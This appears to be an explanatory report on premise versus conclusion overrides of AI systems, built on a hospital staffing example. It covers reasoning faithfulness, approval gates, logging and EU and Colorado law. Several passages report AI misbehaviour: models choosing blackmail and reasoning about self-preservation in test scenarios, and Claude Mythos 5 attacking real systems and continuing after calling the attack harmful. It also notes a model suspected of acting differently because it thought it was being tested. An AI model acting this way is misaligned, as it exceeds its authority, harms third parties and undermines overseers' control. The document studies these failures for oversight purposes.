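| Stops the agent | The agency hears nothing, and the rota stays unfinished | The booking stands, but the agent takes no further steps |

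Once the email has gone, rerunning the original calculation with the corrected forecast shows only what the hospital should have done. The overseer needs to know what to do now that 4 nurses are booked, so the new run must include the booking as a premise. If the agency charges in full for late cancellations, for example, the cheapest plan may be to keep the nurses and cancel some overtime. Restarting from an earlier step can even make things worse if the agent repeats the booking, which could bring 4 more nurses. Repeating a literature search, by contrast, only takes a little time and money.

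A locked record of completed steps does not solve this problem. *Task-State Governance* (2026) points out that plan-based systems protect the plan's history but not the facts held in outside applications. Its own method checks those applications again. For the hospital, that means checking the agency's booking system, because a "completed" mark beside step 4 does not show whether the agency accepted the request or has since cancelled it.

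It is better to catch irreversible steps before the agent takes them. Magentic-UI's developers classify each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. The agent can scroll a page without approval but always needs the user's approval to upload a file. For uncertain cases, such as clicking a button, a language model decides whether to ask. Participants wanted to approve payments, but half of them saw no need to approve adding an item to a shopping cart. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents prefer drafts, trial runs and reversible deletions. If the agent saves its email as a draft, the overseer can still correct the forecast before the email goes out.

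Even if an overseer can edit every premise, she needs to be able to reject an action or stop the agent. She may see that an email is wrong without knowing which premise produced it, and she may not have the 18 minutes that developers spent, on average, on a Waypoint plan. A premise edit also works only if the model reasons from the edited premise. A rejection in LangChain's software doesn't depend on the model's reasoning, because the software pauses before the email tool runs.

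When the overseer rejects an action, the model receives the rejection as feedback and continues, so it might try to book the nurses through the agency's website instead. If she wants no booking at all, she has to change the instruction, block both routes or stop the agent.

The rejection also has to work reliably. LangChain lets developers write a rule that decides which actions need review, and the software checks the rule again when the agent resumes. Suppose a hospital requires review only outside office hours. The agent proposes an email at 7:00, and the overseer rejects it at 9:05. By then the rule no longer requires review, so the software discards her rejection and sends the email. LangChain tells developers to write rules that always give the same result for the same action.

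## Does an AI agent's answer follow from the edited premise?

When the overseer changes the hospital's forecast from 200 to 220, a formula that divides by 5 has to return 44 nurses, but a language model doesn't have to. It may have recommended 40 because last winter's plan had 40, and then written "200 ÷ 5 = 40" to justify the figure. If so, it could recommend 40 again even after reading the new forecast. If it does recommend 44, the change might be due to chance, because language models usually choose their words partly at random and can answer the same question differently each time.

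Overriding a premise works only if the model's answer depends on that premise. Researchers call written reasoning "faithful" when the answer depends on it in the way it appears to.

### Putting a mistake into the reasoning

A common test is to edit one step of the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut off a model's reasoning at one step, replaced that step with a mistaken version, and let the model continue before asking for its answer. If the answer changed, the model was probably using its reasoning; if not, it might have reached the answer some other way. *Project Ariadne* (2026) sets out the same test for agents, replacing one step with a contradictory one and rerunning the agent from there.

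An answer can also stay the same because the model noticed the mistake and corrected it. Reasoning models, which are trained to reason at length before answering, do this often. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, took problems that nine such models had all solved and inserted false facts, wrong steps or irrelevant text into each model's own reasoning. Each model then continued from the altered point eight times, and in most conditions the models got nearly every problem right in at least five attempts. Larger models recovered more reliably. Recovery often involved an expression of doubt such as "wait" and could more than triple the length of the reasoning.

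Correcting errors in their reasoning makes models more accurate, but it could also undo an overseer's edit, which may look like another error. If she changes the forecast to 220 in the agent's reasoning while the forecast document still gives 200, the agent might check the document and change the figure back. She should change the document as well.

The record can also mislead an auditor, because the answer may not follow from the steps above it. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models often give the right answer even when an inserted error has corrupted their written reasoning.

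### Correcting a checklist

Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, came closer to testing a real premise override. They chose tasks in which a fixed rule turns intermediate findings into an answer, so every edit has exactly one correct result. In one task, a model grades a chemistry answer by filling in a rubric of true-or-false items and then giving a score. The researchers changed some of the items and asked for the score again.

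The table shows how often the answers of the two largest models agreed with their findings, before and after an edit.

| Task | Llama 3.1 70B, before | Llama 3.1 70B, after | Qwen3 235B, before | Qwen3 235B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking a chemistry answer from a rubric | 70% | 77% | 83% | 83% |
| Judging a claim from yes-or-no questions | 81% | 74% | 45% | 12% |
| Checking a statement with a database query | 47% | 64% | 66% | 77% |
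| Predicting a program's output from a list of its steps | 60% | 47% | 74% | 17% |

The drop in the last row probably occurred because the models could still see the program, so they could work out its output directly and ignore the edited steps. But a chemistry score is hard to produce without adding up the rubric. An edit is therefore more likely to work when the model has no other way to reach the answer, and less likely to work on an agent that can see last winter's staffing plan.

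Models were more likely to follow an edit that made a correct finding wrong than one that corrected a wrong finding. This is discouraging for overseers, who mostly want to make corrections. But the researchers could test corrections only where a model had already made a mistake, and those cases may have been harder.

Somov and colleagues tried three remedies. One was to tell the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to treat the findings as the ultimate truth. This raised the share of chemistry cases that were consistent both before and after the edit from 52% to 63%, but lowered the share for judging claims from 31% to 21%. Another was to train the model to prefer answers that followed the edits, which raised the chemistry share to 73% but left the share for judging claims at 29%.

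The most effective remedy was to have the model pass the findings to an ordinary program, which applied the rule and produced the final answer. In most cases, this reduced the loss of consistency to less than 3 percentage points. The argument-scoring system that Freedman and colleagues built divides the work in a similar way. The method works only if someone can write down the rule, and the model still has to pass on the edited findings instead of its original ones.

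The percentages may not apply to current agents, because these models are older than today's leading ones and the researchers switched off Qwen3's reasoning mode. An organisation would have to test its own agents.

### How much of the reasoning to replace

An overseer who edits one sentence of an agent's reasoning may leave the decision intact later in the text. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) asked small language models to archive unlocked files and leave locked ones alone. They built pairs of situations that differed only in whether one file was locked. When they edited only the statements about the lock in finished reasoning, the agent's choice to move the file or leave it changed in only one pair. But one model, which never moved the locked file when using its own reasoning, moved it in 43 of 114 pairs when given the entire reasoning written for the unlocked version.

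The agent seemed to follow the conclusions and plan in the reasoning rather than the isolated fact. If the staffing agent's reasoning ends with "so no agency nurses are needed", changing 200 to 220 near the top may have no effect. The overseer should delete everything after the old figure and have the agent reason again.

Correct facts alone did not reliably make the same model follow the rule either. Mouseli and Moayedi placed an accurate table of every file's status just before the model's next command and did not let it reason first. It still broke the rule in 32% of its attempts to move or delete a file, compared with 6% when it reasoned for itself.

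Deleting old reasoning can also make the answer more accurate. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) found that removing a failed line of reasoning raised accuracy by roughly 8% to 14%, and that such lines can bias a model even after it has abandoned them. If the overseer can't delete the old text, she should at least say that she is correcting it. In *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2025) inserted steps into models' reasoning and found that the models usually followed explicit corrections more often than steps that continued the argument.

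She may also edit a premise that never affected the answer. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied test scenarios in which models resort to blackmail and write about self-preservation. They generated many alternative continuations and found that the sentences about self-preservation had little effect on whether the model chose blackmail. Handwritten edits to the reasoning also had small and unstable effects on decisions, compared with choosing among continuations the model had produced itself.

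Even when an edit changes the answer, the original answer may not have depended on that step. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, gave a small model look-up puzzles and changed its stated steps in two ways. Rewriting a step in the text produced the predicted new answer in 88% of cases. Changing the model's internal representation of the step, without changing the text, did so in 77%. The rewritten text may have given the model something new to respond to. An overseer needs the first figure to judge whether her edit will work, but an auditor needs the second to judge whether the model relied on its stated reasoning. In a smaller model, the success rate for internal changes fell from 68% on two-step puzzles to 30% on six-step ones.

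### Changing a fact the model has learned

Some premises, such as how long norovirus lasts, are in the model's weights. Suppose a developer edits the weights so that the model says the illness lasts four days instead of two. Its staffing advice should change too, because nurses who catch the virus will miss more shifts. But unlike a truth maintenance system, a language model has no list of which conclusions depend on which facts. It may have learned about the illness and about sick leave from different texts, so an edit that changes its answer about the illness can leave its staffing advice unchanged.

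In 2023, Roi Cohen and colleagues tested whether editing one fact in a language model also changes its answers to questions that depend on that fact. Their test set, RippleEdits, contains about 5,000 factual edits. The leading methods for editing a model's weights did not change the dependent answers consistently. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better.

A newer method trains the model on many artificial documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treat the new fact as true. *Believe It or Not* (2025) found that this works best when the documents agree with one another and reinforce the fact directly, and that the apparent credibility of their sources matters much less. A developer using this method can't rely on the model to give a health ministry's figure more weight than a blogger's.

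Models hold facts from a prompt less firmly than facts they were trained on. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) compared models trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact with a model trained to believe any facts in a marked part of its prompt. The second approach worked better than ordinary prompting, but the model gave up the belief when someone argued against it over several turns. Similarly, if an overseer types "norovirus lasts four days" into the instructions, the agent may drop the premise after reading a document that contradicts it. Training the agent on the premise would probably make it last longer, but would also affect every later task and take too long for an outbreak expected next week.

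### Accepting a false premise

A model can also accept its inputs too readily. If the overseer types 2,200 admissions by mistake, a formula will still recommend 440 nurses. A language model could point out that the hospital has never had so many patients and check whether she meant 220. Ideally, it would follow her edits and flag any that conflict with other evidence.

A person who can correct a system by editing its reasoning can also mislead it that way. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) tested a robot-control model that writes out its reasoning before it moves. Inserting correct reasoning recovered 47.8 percentage points of the lost success rate when the model's instruction was wrong, and inserting wrong reasoning lowered the success rate by 20.8 points when the instruction was right. The file agents made a similar mistake when they moved locked files after reading someone else's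 reasoning, even though their own history showed that the files were locked.

The wording of a premise may also affect the agent's answer. The UK AI Security Institute's *Ask Don't Tell* (2026) found that the phrasing of a user's input affects sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. An overseer could ask "Is there evidence of an outbreak?" before telling the agent there is one.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes four incidents in which a false premise had more serious consequences. In tests of hacking skill, Claude models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet, and they broke into real systems.

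One of them, Claude Mythos 5, kept describing its surroundings as a simulation. Anthropic later showed each piece of evidence on its own to separate copies of the model, and they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly reached that judgement in its reasoning for about 1% of the evidence. It could recognise the evidence, but interpreted it differently in the middle of a task.

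When Anthropic replayed parts of the incident with stronger signs that the systems were real, the model acknowledged much more often that they might be real but took the harmful actions about as often as before, so the false premise alone does not explain those actions. The model gave up its original route only after an unambiguous statement that the target was on the public internet, and in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated alternative.

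### A premise that changed what the model said but not what it did

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar gap after an incident of its own. According to AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), Mythos 5 tried to attack a real software project during a test in July 2026. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident with simulated tools, so nothing could reach the real internet. They edited the model's summary of its work so far, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the project's maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test.

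After about four edits, the model usually answered, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 edits. Adding a section with an instruction not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 runs.

An overseer who has changed a fact therefore has to check the override by looking at what the agent does, not by asking whether it accepts the new fact. She may also need to add an instruction, because the new fact changes the agent's action only if the agent draws the right conclusion from it. If she corrects the forecast to show that the hospital needs no agency nurses, she should also tell the agent not to book any.

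A model can become less likely to follow an instruction as it takes more turns after reading it. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems the exercise covered, the model stopped at once in 90% of runs if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if it had taken three more turns since then. An approval step that blocks the email tool doesn't depend on how recently the model read the rule.

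These were hacking tests with some safeguards switched off, so the rates are weak evidence of how often a staffing agent would ignore a premise. Newer models also did better. Järviniemi and colleagues saw no attacks from Claude Opus 5.5, although they think this may be partly because it suspected it was being tested. But six of the seven models they compared often continued an attack that those same models described as harmful when asked.

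### Testing an override with paired runs

An overseer can test whether a premise matters by running the agent many times with the old premise and many times with the new one, keeping everything else the same, including the model version, instructions, other documents and tool results. The overseer should simulate the tools, as in both investigations, because otherwise 100 test runs could send 100 emails to the nursing agency.

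Suppose the agent approves or refuses a ward's request for an extra nurse, and the overseer wants to know whether a reported outbreak affects its decision. It approves 30 of 50 runs without the outbreak (60%) and 31 of 50 with it (62%). The standard error, which measures how much the difference between the two rates would typically vary by chance, is

√[p₁(1 − p₁) ÷ n + p₂(1 − p₂) ÷ n]

where p₁ and p₂ are the approval rates and n is the number of runs with each premise. Here it is about 10 percentage points, so a difference of 2 points is well within chance. This doesn't prove that the agent ignored the outbreak. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 17 points fewer approvals to 21 points more, so 50 runs each could easily miss a moderate effect.

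To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, she needs roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

runs with each premise. Telling 60% from 40% takes about 95 runs each, or 190 in total. Telling 60% from 50% takes about 385 each, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of runs. A premise that ought to settle the question needs far fewer. If the outbreak should raise approvals from 60% to 90%, about 30 runs each are enough.

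She should decide beforehand how large an effect she expects. If hospital policy requires approval whenever there is an outbreak, a rise in the approval rate from 60% to 80% may be statistically significant, but the agent still breaks the policy in one run out of five.

A third set of runs can show whether rewording alone changes approvals. The overseer rewrites the old premise without changing its meaning, for example from "no outbreak reported" to "there are no reports of an outbreak". If approvals change as much as they did when she announced an outbreak, she can't attribute the earlier change to the outbreak.

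With the formulas above, checking the results after every few runs and stopping as soon as they look convincing makes false alarms more likely, because a chance difference has many opportunities to appear. UK AISI has released a tool called optstop that keeps running tests where the uncertainty is high and stops where estimates are precise or stable enough.

Researchers who can see a model's word probabilities can avoid some of the random variation. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (Im, Oldfield and colleagues, 2026) keeps the model's response fixed and measures how a change to the prompt alters the probability of each next word. An overseer who uses an agent through an ordinary interface usually sees only the words, so she has to repeat the runs.

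Two runs are enough to show the effect of an edit in a conventional model, because the same inputs always give the same result and the whole difference comes from the edit. A model that uses random simulations can be just as repeatable if the software reuses the same random numbers. This repeatability helped the Bank of England isolate the effect of energy prices when it reran its 2021 forecast. The hospital might need 190 runs to learn as much about one premise of a language-model agent, and it would have to repeat them when the developer updated the model. For a decision as simple as dividing admissions by 5, the hospital would do better to let the agent find the forecast and use a formula for the division.

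## Who is accountable after each kind of override?

Months after an override, investigators may be unable to rerun the system that made the recommendation because the developer has updated the model. A coroner examining a death on an understaffed ward would then have to rely on what the hospital wrote down at the time.

### What should each record contain?

A record of a premise override needs the old and new values, the source of the new one, the person who made the change, the model version, and the results before and after the change. A record of a conclusion override needs the system's recommendation, the decision, the reason for it, and what the person saw before deciding. Here are both records for the hospital's outbreak, with invented details.

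| | Premise override | Conclusion override |
|---|---|---|
| Item changed | Admissions forecast | Number of nurses |
| System's value | 200 | 40 |
| Overseer's value | 220 | 44 |
| Source or reason | Public health notice about norovirus in two schools; earlier outbreaks added about 10% | "Outbreak nearby" |
| Person and time | M. Lopez, duty manager, Monday 8:40 | M. Lopez, duty manager, Monday 8:40 |
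| Model version | Staffing planner 3.2 | Staffing planner 3.2 |
| Results before | 40 nurses, 240 beds | 40 nurses, 240 beds |
| Results after | 44 nurses, 264 beds | 44 nurses, 240 beds |
| What she saw | Not recorded | The forecast and the recommendation, but not the number of patients per nurse |

The two records can answer different questions later.

| Later question | Premise override | Conclusion override |
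|---|---|---|
| How many patients did she expect? | 220 | Unclear, because "outbreak nearby" gives no number |
| Was she right? | Compare 220 with actual admissions | Hard to check, because nobody directly observes how many nurses a hospital needed |
| What would a new model recommend, given what she knew? | Enter 220 and run it | Unknown |
| Did she know that the plan assumed 5 patients per nurse? | Unknown | Probably not, because she did not see it |
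| Did she think 44 nurses would be enough? | Unknown | Presumably, because she chose that number |

After a premise override, the hospital should also record that the overseer saw and approved the recomputed plan. After a conclusion override, it should save all the premises behind the original recommendation so that an auditor can work out the implied premises. If a language model produced the plan, the hospital should also keep the instructions, documents, tool results and both answers, since a rerun might give a different answer even without an edit.

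The log should also record the weeks in which she accepts the recommendation. If it contains only overrides, it shows that she chose 44 nurses but not who accepted 40, although accepting 40 was also a decision.

### What EU law requires

EU bank rules require lenders to document both kinds of override, but the EU's general laws on AI and personal data are less specific. These laws mostly concern decisions about individuals, so they would probably not cover decisions about how many nurses work on a ward. They would cover a hospital's use of AI to screen nurses' job applications, which the AI Act treats as high-risk.

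Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. It lets overseers override conclusions by giving them the power to "disregard, override or reverse" an output, in the wording on the European Commission's page. The article doesn't mention changing an input and running the system again, although a broad reading of the separate power to "intervene in the operation" might include it. Article 26 deals with premises by requiring an organisation that controls the data it feeds into a high-risk system to make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative.

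High-risk systems must also log events automatically, and organisations that use them must keep any logs they control for at least six months. The Act does not generally require the logs to record who overrode a recommendation or why. But for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist, the logs must include the input that led to a match and identify the people who verified it. A hospital using another kind of high-risk system could delete its logs after the required six months, before a rejected applicant's case reaches court.

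None of these high-risk duties applies yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already applies and gives the person affected two separate rights. Suppose a screening system rejects a nurse because its data show that her professional registration has expired, although she has renewed it. Under Article 16, she can have the hospital correct the data. That changes a premise, but the article doesn't oblige the hospital to rerun the system or reconsider her application.

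If her data are correct and the system rejected her because of a two-year career break, she has no error to correct, but Article 22 may let her contest the decision itself. It covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. Where the GDPR permits such a decision because of a contract or her consent, she can give her point of view, contest the result and demand that a human intervene.

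If a recruiter genuinely weighs the system's recommendation before rejecting an applicant, the decision is no longer solely automated and the applicant loses the protection of Article 22, though she can still correct her data. Having a nominal human reviewer does not always remove that protection. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

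### Colorado's new law

Colorado's 2024 AI law, which never took effect, paired the same two remedies more closely. It would have let a person correct the data behind an adverse decision and appeal the decision, with human review where technically feasible. *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) reported that the governor signed a narrower replacement on 14 May 2026 and that a pending lawsuit by the AI company x.AI might delay the replacement. On 20 November, *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave the new law's starting date as 1 January 2027.

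The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), keeps both remedies. A person who receives an adverse decision can ask how to correct inaccurate personal data and request human review and reconsideration "to the extent commercially reasonable". The organisation must keep records for at least three years. The law exempts most decisions by healthcare providers covered by federal health-privacy law, but not their employment decisions, so the nurse could use these remedies if she applied to a hospital in Colorado.

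The right to correct data does not extend to opinions, predictions or scores. This matters when one system's conclusion is another's premise. If the hospital buys a "reliability score" from another company and its system uses it to rank applicants, the nurse can correct the employment dates behind the score but not the score itself. To challenge the score, she has to ask for a human review.

The Colorado Attorney General (2026) proposed draft rules for these remedies in August and has since revised them. Under the August draft, reconsidering a decision after a person corrects her data means repeating the decision-making process with the correct data. Article 16 of the GDPR lacks this step. After a human review, the organisation would have to record the reviewer's identity, authority and training, the times of the review, the evidence available, and the reviewer's access to the system's inputs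 and main factors. It would also have to record whether the reviewer approved, modified or overrode the output, with a written justification. These fields are close to those for a conclusion override in the hospital example.

One of the draft's examples shows why a person who disputes a fact might still need the second remedy. A property company's system predicts that a tenant is unlikely to pay her rent, partly because of past violations of her rental agreement. Investigators had cleared her of some of these violations, but the system can't take that into account, just as the formula in Meehl's example can't account for the professor's broken leg. Running the system again would not help, so the reviewer has to consider the evidence herself and decide whether it changes the outcome.

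### "The model decided"

Suppose the system recommends 40 nurses, the overseer enters 36, and the ward runs short. She can't attribute that number to the system. But if she had lowered the forecast to 180, the system would have recommended 36, and she could claim that she only supplied a forecast and the system set the staffing level.

The hospital itself could not rely on that excuse in Colorado, where the General Assembly wrote into law that using automated technology does not "excuse, justify, or provide a defense to" any legal obligation or liability. For discrimination claims, courts must divide the fault between the system's developer and the organisation that used it. These rules cover the liability of companies, so the hospital still has to decide which of its staff is accountable for the plan.

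In one respect, a premise override makes the overseer easier to hold to account, because she has made a claim that others can check. If she forecasts 180 patients and 200 arrive, the hospital's board can ask what evidence she had. One miss doesn't prove she was careless, but repeated misses in the same direction would need explaining. If she overrides only the conclusion and chooses 36 nurses, her reasoning is harder to test, because she may have expected fewer patients or thought each nurse could handle more.

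A premise override can also divide responsibility more fairly. If 180 patients arrive, as she forecast, and the ward still runs short of nurses, the ratio of 5 patients per nurse is a more likely cause, and whoever set it should explain it. But she may answer for the forecast and somebody else for the ratio, while nobody answers for the plan. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. The hospital can reduce it by requiring a named person to approve the recomputed plan as well as the new forecast.

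### Blaming the nearest person

A person named in a record can be blamed for a decision they had little control over. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, cites the anthropologist Madeleine Elish on this problem. Elish argues that human operators can serve as a "moral crumple zone", absorbing blame to protect the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

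Overriding a conclusion can expose the overseer to blame, because the record shows her figure next to the system's. In a 2021 experiment, Kevin Tobia and colleagues asked 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor whose treatment decision had harmed a patient. When an AI system had recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who rejected the advice more harshly than doctors who accepted it. When the system had recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice and giving standard care did not similarly protect doctors from harsh judgment. An overseer who expects to be judged this way has a personal reason to accept a recommendation she doubts. The experiment didn't include doctors who corrected a premise, so it doesn't show whether they would be blamed less.

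An overseer who accepts the recommendation can also be blamed, since investigators can point out that she had the power to reject it. Sometimes overseers can't use this power in practice. EDPS describes a Polish system that sorted jobseekers into three categories between 2014 and 2019. Employment advisers could officially override the category, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. Blaming an adviser for failing to override would be unfair if her manager had forbidden it.

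The same paper lists four conditions for effective oversight, from Sterz and colleagues. The overseer needs a means of intervening, enough information to evaluate the decision, the freedom to override it, and intentions that fit the role. The first three are also a reasonable test of how much blame she deserves. If the hospital's software lets her edit the forecast but hides the patient-to-nurse ratio, she can fairly be held accountable for the forecast but not for the ratio. This is a good reason to record what she saw and was allowed to change after a premise override too.

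Many of the worst failures come from a premise that no front-line overseer chose. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared welfare claimants' reported income with tax records and sent them demands for repayment. It often spread a year's income evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned $26,000 in six months and nothing in the other six would appear to have earned $1,000 every fortnight, including those in which she had truthfully reported no income. Staff were formally responsible for checking the debts, but managers put volume ahead of accuracy, according to EDPS. A log of acceptances as well as overrides would have shown which employees let each debt through, but the people accountable for the averaging were those who adopted it and kept using it.

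### When the overseer agrees with the system

When an overseer agrees with a system, it is hard to tell whether she made up her own mind. EDPS cites an external audit that found police officers followed the recommendations of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases.

High agreement doesn't prove that people are deferring to a system. On a yes-or-no question, a person and a system that are each right 90% of the time, with unrelated errors, will agree in 82% of cases (0.9² + 0.1²). To agree 95% of the time without one influencing the other, each would have to be right in more than 97% of cases, which is hard to achieve when predicting violence. But if both rely on the same evidence, they will tend to make the same errors and agree more often than this calculation suggests.

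Colorado's revised draft rules, from October 2026, would settle the doubt by presuming that an output influenced a decision if it was about the person concerned, the decision-maker reviewed it, and it was consistent with the outcome. Crenshaw (2026) describes this presumption in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. Crenshaw objects that it treats correlation as causation, and so catches a trained reviewer who reaches the same answer independently. That is a fair objection to the presumption taken alone, but an organisation can rebut the presumption with evidence from the time of the decision, such as proof that the reviewer independently examined substantial information.

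The overseer can create such evidence most easily by recording her own judgement before she sees the recommendation. EDPS describes this practice in radiology, where some clinicians are encouraged to make their own judgement first. If the hospital's overseer wrote down 40 nurses before the system recommended 40, a later reader could be fairly confident that she had not copied the recommendation.

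Laws differ on whether genuine human involvement exempts a decision from their rules. As Zweifel-Keegan explains, California's rules don't apply if a reviewer understands the output, analyses it along with other relevant information and has authority to change the decision. Article 22 of the GDPR has a similar limit. Colorado's law still applies if the output plays more than a trivial part in the decision and affects the outcome. A hospital that put a capable recruiter in charge of its screening system could therefore leave the rejected nurse with fewer rights in California or the EU, but not in Colorado.

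### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

An overseer may accept every fact in the plan and still want more nurses because she thinks the hospital takes too much risk. Suppose she agrees that 200 is the best forecast of admissions and that the standard deviation is 10. If admissions are normally distributed, the risk depends on the number of nurses as follows.

| Nurses | Patients they can look after | Chance of running short | Implied cost of a missing nurse, relative to an idle one |
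|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 200 | 50% | 1 |
| 42 | 210 | 16% | About 5 |
| 44 | 220 | 2% | About 43 |

The last column comes from a standard result about stock levels, which also applies to staff. The expected cost is lowest when

chance of having enough = cost of a missing nurse ÷ (cost of a missing nurse + cost of an idle nurse)

Choosing 44 nurses therefore implies that being one nurse short is about 43 times as bad as having one too many. The right ratio depends on how the hospital weighs patients' safety and nurses' working conditions against other uses of the money, so next week's admissions can't show whether 43 is correct. Somebody has to take responsibility for that choice.

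The overseer could get her 44 nurses by raising the forecast to 220, but she would be recording a forecast she doesn't believe. If 200 patients then arrived, her colleagues would count the difference as a forecasting error. If she entered 44 directly, she would be recording her decision honestly, but another overseer with the same forecast might choose 42 the following week. In both cases, whoever is on duty sets the hospital's tolerance for risk.

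The acceptable chance of running short would be better as an explicit premise set by the hospital's board. An overseer who disagreed with it could ask the board to change it, and the change would apply to every week. If she couldn't wait, she could override the number of nurses and give her view of the risk as the reason. If the software leaves the setting out, a plan for 40 nurses still implies a judgement that being one nurse short is no worse than having one too many, even if nobody at the hospital considered the comparison.

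A human review can also leave such a judgement unexamined. In another example from Colorado's August draft, a shop's system refuses a customer a credit card. The reviewer confirms the refusal because the system worked properly and the customer's credit score was below the shop's threshold. The draft requires nothing more. The customer can't correct the data, because they are accurate, and the reviewer takes the threshold as given. Whoever set the threshold decided how many reliable customers the shop would turn away to avoid one bad debt, but the customer has no way to make that person explain the decision.

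AI advice can change how people make this trade-off without anyone deciding to. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether a set of 16 words contained a theme. Some got recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Their overall accuracy did not differ significantly from that of people without AI, but they accepted a theme on weaker evidence, which means more false alarms and fewer misses for a person of the same ability. People who used AI to explore the evidence, without a recommendation, required about as much evidence as people without AI. Knowing more about the task didn't prevent the shift.

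Mistakes in word puzzles harm no one, so people might keep to their standards more carefully in a hospital. But if the effect carries over, an overseer might call in extra nurses on weaker evidence when a system recommends it than she would on her own. The hospital could detect this by comparing her balance of false alarms and misses with the one the board chose.

An organisation also cannot assume that its overseers will correct its values. EDPS summarises experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. The professionals were no more likely to follow recommendations from an AI system designed to be fair than from one that was not, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. If a hospital's managers reward low staffing costs, an overseer who can change both the premises and the conclusion may still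 plan for 40 nurses.

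## Which kind of override is easier to manipulate?

An overseer whose managers reward low staffing costs may want a certain number of nurses before she looks at any evidence. The people who supply the system's information may also want a particular result. The AI system can steer the overseer by choosing which of its assumptions to show her.

### Working backwards from the result

A manager who wants 44 nurses for reasons unrelated to patients can replace the system's recommendation of 40 with 44. Anyone who compares the two numbers will notice the change, though they may not find a recorded reason for it. She can also try different premises until the system recommends 44. This is called goal-seeking, and people with diabetes do it when they enter a snack they don't eat to get the insulin dose they want.

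How far she can move the result depends on how much each premise can change without looking odd (dᵢ) and how much one unit of that change shifts the result (sᵢ). The largest shift she can get from unremarkable changes is roughly

Σ |sᵢ| dᵢ

The formula ignores the signs because she can choose the direction of each change.

| Premise | Original value | Unremarkable change | Effect of one unit | Nurses gained |
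|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions | 200 | +10 | +0.2 nurses | 2 |
| Patients per nurse | 5 | −0.25 | −8 nurses | 2 |

Each premise changes by only 5%, but together they raise the recommendation from 40 to 44 (210 ÷ 4.75 = 44.2). She has made two claims that others can check, but if admissions normally vary by 10 patients from week to week, they can't detect the manipulation from one week's figures.

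Someone who overrides premises to inflate a staffing plan can add more nurses if the plan has more premises. Shifting nine premises by 2 nurses each would add 18 nurses. Honest errors partly cancel, because some raise the result and others lower it. If the errors are independent and each is typically worth 2 nurses, their combined effect is typically 2 × √9, or 6 nurses. A reviewer who checked the premises one at a time would find nothing unusual, although together the overrides move the result three times as far as honest errors usually would.

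If a language model makes the decision, the manager may not have to change any premise. The agent in the earlier example approved 60% of identical requests for an extra nurse and refused the rest. A manager who wants a refusal and runs the agent five times has a 92% chance of getting at least one (1 − 0.6⁵). If she saves only that run, the refusal will look like an ordinary recommendation.

### Optimistic budget forecasts

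Governments have a strong motive to choose convenient premises. If a finance ministry forecasts faster economic growth, it can forecast more tax revenue and a smaller deficit without raising taxes or cutting spending.

The best-known case is Reagan's first budget plan, in February 1981, which combined a large tax cut with higher defence spending and still promised a balanced budget by 1984. His budget director, David Stockman, later wrote that "it all depended upon Rosy Scenario", a line that Muris (2004) quotes as the usual evidence against the plan. In an account published by the Cato Institute, a participant agrees that officials dramatically revised the economic assumptions at the last moment, over the protests of several advisers, but maintains that the argument was about inflation, not growth.

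We would expect goal-seeking to produce a late revision, but people also revise forecasts late for honest reasons. Muris (2000), in *Ronald Reagan And The Rise Of Large Deficits*, argues that the forecast was at most mildly optimistic. Budget projections at the time already showed massive surpluses, which implied that the government could cut taxes, spend more on defence and still balance the budget.

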